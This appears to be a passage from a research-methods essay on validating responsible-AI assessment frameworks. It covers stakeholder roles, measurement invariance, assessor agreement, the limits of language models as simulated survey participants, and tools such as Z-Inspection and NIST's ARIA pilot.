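A detailed explanation helps the applicant who receives it but may put a past customer's privacy at risk. If researchers survey people only as applicants, they may be asking them whether they would give up someone else's privacy. Researchers should recruit people who have recently applied for a job, loan or insurance policy, and randomly assign half to judge the explanation as the applicant and half as the past customer.

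The questions must also mean the same thing in each domain, a property known as measurement invariance. Asked how important an explanation is, a job applicant may think of advice for the next interview, while a borrower may think of evidence for a complaint. Psychologists usually test for three levels of invariance, using several questions about each value:

1. **Configural:** the same questions group together in each domain.
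2. **Metric:** the questions are equally sensitive, so a given difference in how much people care changes their answers by the same amount.
3. **Scalar:** people who care equally give the same answers on average.

Researchers need the first two levels to compare how values relate to each other across domains. They need the third as well to compare averages, for example to conclude that people care more about privacy in lending than in hiring.

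Poor questions can create a false difference between domains. For example, the true correlation between caring about privacy and caring about explainability might be 0.5 in both hiring and lending. In hiring, 80 per cent of the variation in answers to each question might reflect real differences in how much people care, and the rest noise. In lending, the figure might be only 50 per cent because the questions are confusing. The measured correlations would then be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 in hiring and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in lending, so the two values would seem less closely related in lending. Interviewing a few people from each domain about how they understand the questions can reveal such problems before the main survey.

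### Checking that assessors agree

If people use a framework to judge systems, at least two assessors should judge the same systems independently and record their verdicts before discussing them. In the invented example below, two assessors judge whether privacy conflicts with explainability in 20 hiring systems and 20 lending systems.

| | Hiring | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Both see a conflict | 8 | 16 |
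| Only the first assessor does | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second assessor does | 2 | 2 |
| Neither does | 8 | 0 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa (agreement corrected for chance) | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The assessors agree on 80 per cent of the systems in each domain. But in lending, each of them sees a conflict in 18 of the 20 systems, so they would agree on 82 per cent by chance. Their verdicts are therefore no evidence that they can tell lending systems with a conflict from those without one. A framework can be reliable in one domain but not in another, and a single figure for both would hide this.

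If assessors disagree because one missed a document or misunderstood a criterion, clearer instructions may help. If they know the same facts but disagree about how much leakage is acceptable, they have different values, and more training would only teach them to give the same answer.

### When stakeholders disagree

People affected by the same system can have opposing interests. *De-centering the (Traditional) user* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a music streaming service. Listeners want to enjoy themselves, artists want income and recognition, and the service wants revenue. If the service recommends popular songs to earn more, less well-known artists may struggle to find an audience. Songwriters and concert venues are also affected, even if they never use the recommendations.

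This makes it harder to compare applications, because each has different stakeholders with different things to gain or lose. A measure such as the number of times a song appears in playlists has no direct equivalent in lending. Researchers can compare roles instead. In the privacy example, each application has someone who receives the explanation, someone whose data it might reveal, and an organisation that provides it.

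Researchers should report the results for each role separately. If 80 per cent of applicants accept a detailed explanation but only 20 per cent of past customers do, the average of 50 per cent describes neither group. A majority vote would also be a poor rule, since many applicants might gain a little while one past customer loses a job because the explanation revealed an illness. The organisation running the assessment should decide beforehand whether any group can veto a design, who makes the final decision and how they must justify it. These are political choices, and a validation study can show only their consequences.

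Who is invited also affects which values the assessment covers. For *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024), researchers discussed a draft list of values with about 40 people. Of the 29 who stated their background, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all were based in the United States. The researchers expected this and added ideas from other sources, including African philosophy, but written sources can't replace talking to people who live by the traditions they describe.

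### Language models as simulated participants

A study with many scenarios and several groups of people is expensive, so some researchers ask language models to answer as if they were the participants. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and had GPT-4 simulate the answers. Its predictions of 469 effects correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of groups of people. The correlation remained high for experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so memorization alone can't explain it.

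However, the predicted effects were too large. An earlier version of the study reported a correlation of 0.85, but *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in effects between demographic groups.

The second weakness is serious for research on context because a trade-off that changes between hiring and lending is an interaction, and simulations are much worse at reproducing interactions than main effects. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), simulated participants reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects in published media research but only 27 per cent of the interactions. Some of the original interactions may have been false, since interactions often fail to replicate with real people too. Even so, a simulation that finds no difference between hiring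 and lending is weak evidence that none exists.

Simulated people also differ too little from one another. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. The answers of these "digital twins" varied less than people's on 94 per cent of the 164 outcomes, and their average correlation with the real person's answers was only 0.20. The twins' average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking ten people.

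The twins' answers also showed more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than their human counterparts' answers did, and less concern that targeted online advertising intrudes on privacy. A company that tested its hiring tool on simulated applicants could therefore underestimate real applicants' objections.

Tests focused on privacy were no more encouraging. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) asked nine models to predict how 1,000 people had answered questions about sharing data with chatbots and other AI systems. Most of the questions had four or five possible answers, and the best model matched 40.4 per cent of people's responses. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference.

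Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, compared 12 models with the results of 15 earlier studies of people. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer models were not reliably better. Some simulations scored above 95 on tests of behaviour. The scoring formula for these tests compares how often the simulated people do something under two conditions, such as with and without a promise of confidentiality. If the condition makes no difference, the score is 50. A score above 95 requires them to do it about 63 times as often under one condition as under the other. Few experiments on real people find effects that large, so simulations may get the highest scores by exaggerating effects.

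Simulations may be more useful for preparing a survey than for replacing one. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) published GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had put them to Baltimore-area residents. The model ranked the questions fairly well by their average answer (a correlation of 0.71) and very well by how much city and county residents would differ (0.88). It did not reliably predict which questions would divide opinion most or which would separate conservatives from liberals, although these two groups differed little on most of the questions. Researchers could use such a simulation to drop questions that nearly everyone is likely to answer the same way.

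Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* against the common practice of showing that a model matches people in one study and then trusting it to support conclusions about people in a related one. Small errors can badly distort a comparison if they are more common in one group than in another. In one demonstration they cite, a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly, but the effect estimated from its labels was off by roughly 30 per cent.

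They recommend statistical calibration instead. Researchers survey some real people, compare their answers with the model's predictions for them, and use the differences to correct a larger set of simulated answers. The benefit depends on how well the predictions track individual answers. Even with unlimited simulated answers, *n* real people give at most as precise an estimate as *n* / (1 − *r*²) real people would alone, where *r* is the correlation between predicted and real answers. At the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found, 200 people would give at most as precise an estimate as about 208. With a correlation of 0.7, the limit would be about 392.

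Calibration also has to be repeated for new uses. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) concludes that researchers should validate each combination of model version, prompt and setting. Measurement invariance can fail between people and models, as it can between hiring and lending. In a personality study reported in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), questions often grouped together in similar ways for people and their digital twins, but no comparison reached the metric level of invariance. More than half the questions differed between people and their twins in how strongly they were related to the underlying traits.

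### How far existing tools have been tested

Few assessment tools have gone through anything like these steps. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluate tools for responsible AI, such as guides, software and documentation templates. Most tested whether developers found a tool usable, with little attention to whether it changed how they built AI systems. A team can complete a checklist, find it easy to use, and still release the system it would have released without it.

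Z-Inspection, a voluntary assessment process, has a longer record of use than most. A team that includes technical, legal, ethical and subject experts describes how a system will work in practice, checks the developer's claims against evidence, and identifies conflicts between values. Zicari, who leads the initiative, lists post hoc assessments of tools that predict heart disease, recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls and score lung damage in Covid-19 patients. Teams have also used the process to help design a system that classifies skin lesions and to assess one that maps heathland from satellite images for a Dutch province. Another use was a pilot on generative AI in universities.

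These cases show that teams can apply the process to quite different systems, though four of the six are medical. They don't show whether a second team would find the same problems. Because organisations have to cooperate voluntarily and in good faith, those with the most to hide are unlikely to take part. The cases are therefore not a random sample, and adding more volunteers would not correct this bias.

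The records could still help test the claim about privacy and explainability. Z-Inspection teams use a list of common conflicts that includes privacy versus transparency. They classify each conflict as a true dilemma if no option can serve both values, a practical dilemma if current technology or resources prevent it, or a false dilemma if a third option avoids the conflict. If independent teams mostly classified this conflict as practical or false, a framework that treats the two values as natural opposites would need to change.

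The American standards agency NIST designed its pilot of ARIA, a programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, to compare applications. The pilot used three scenarios, in which a chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals for people with particular needs, or give travel advice. Each scenario combined tests of the model, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and ordinary use by members of the public, so researchers can check whether a problem found in the laboratory also appears in ordinary use. But the scenarios all involve chatbots and fairly low stakes, so the results can't show whether the same methods would work for a system that refuses someone a loan.
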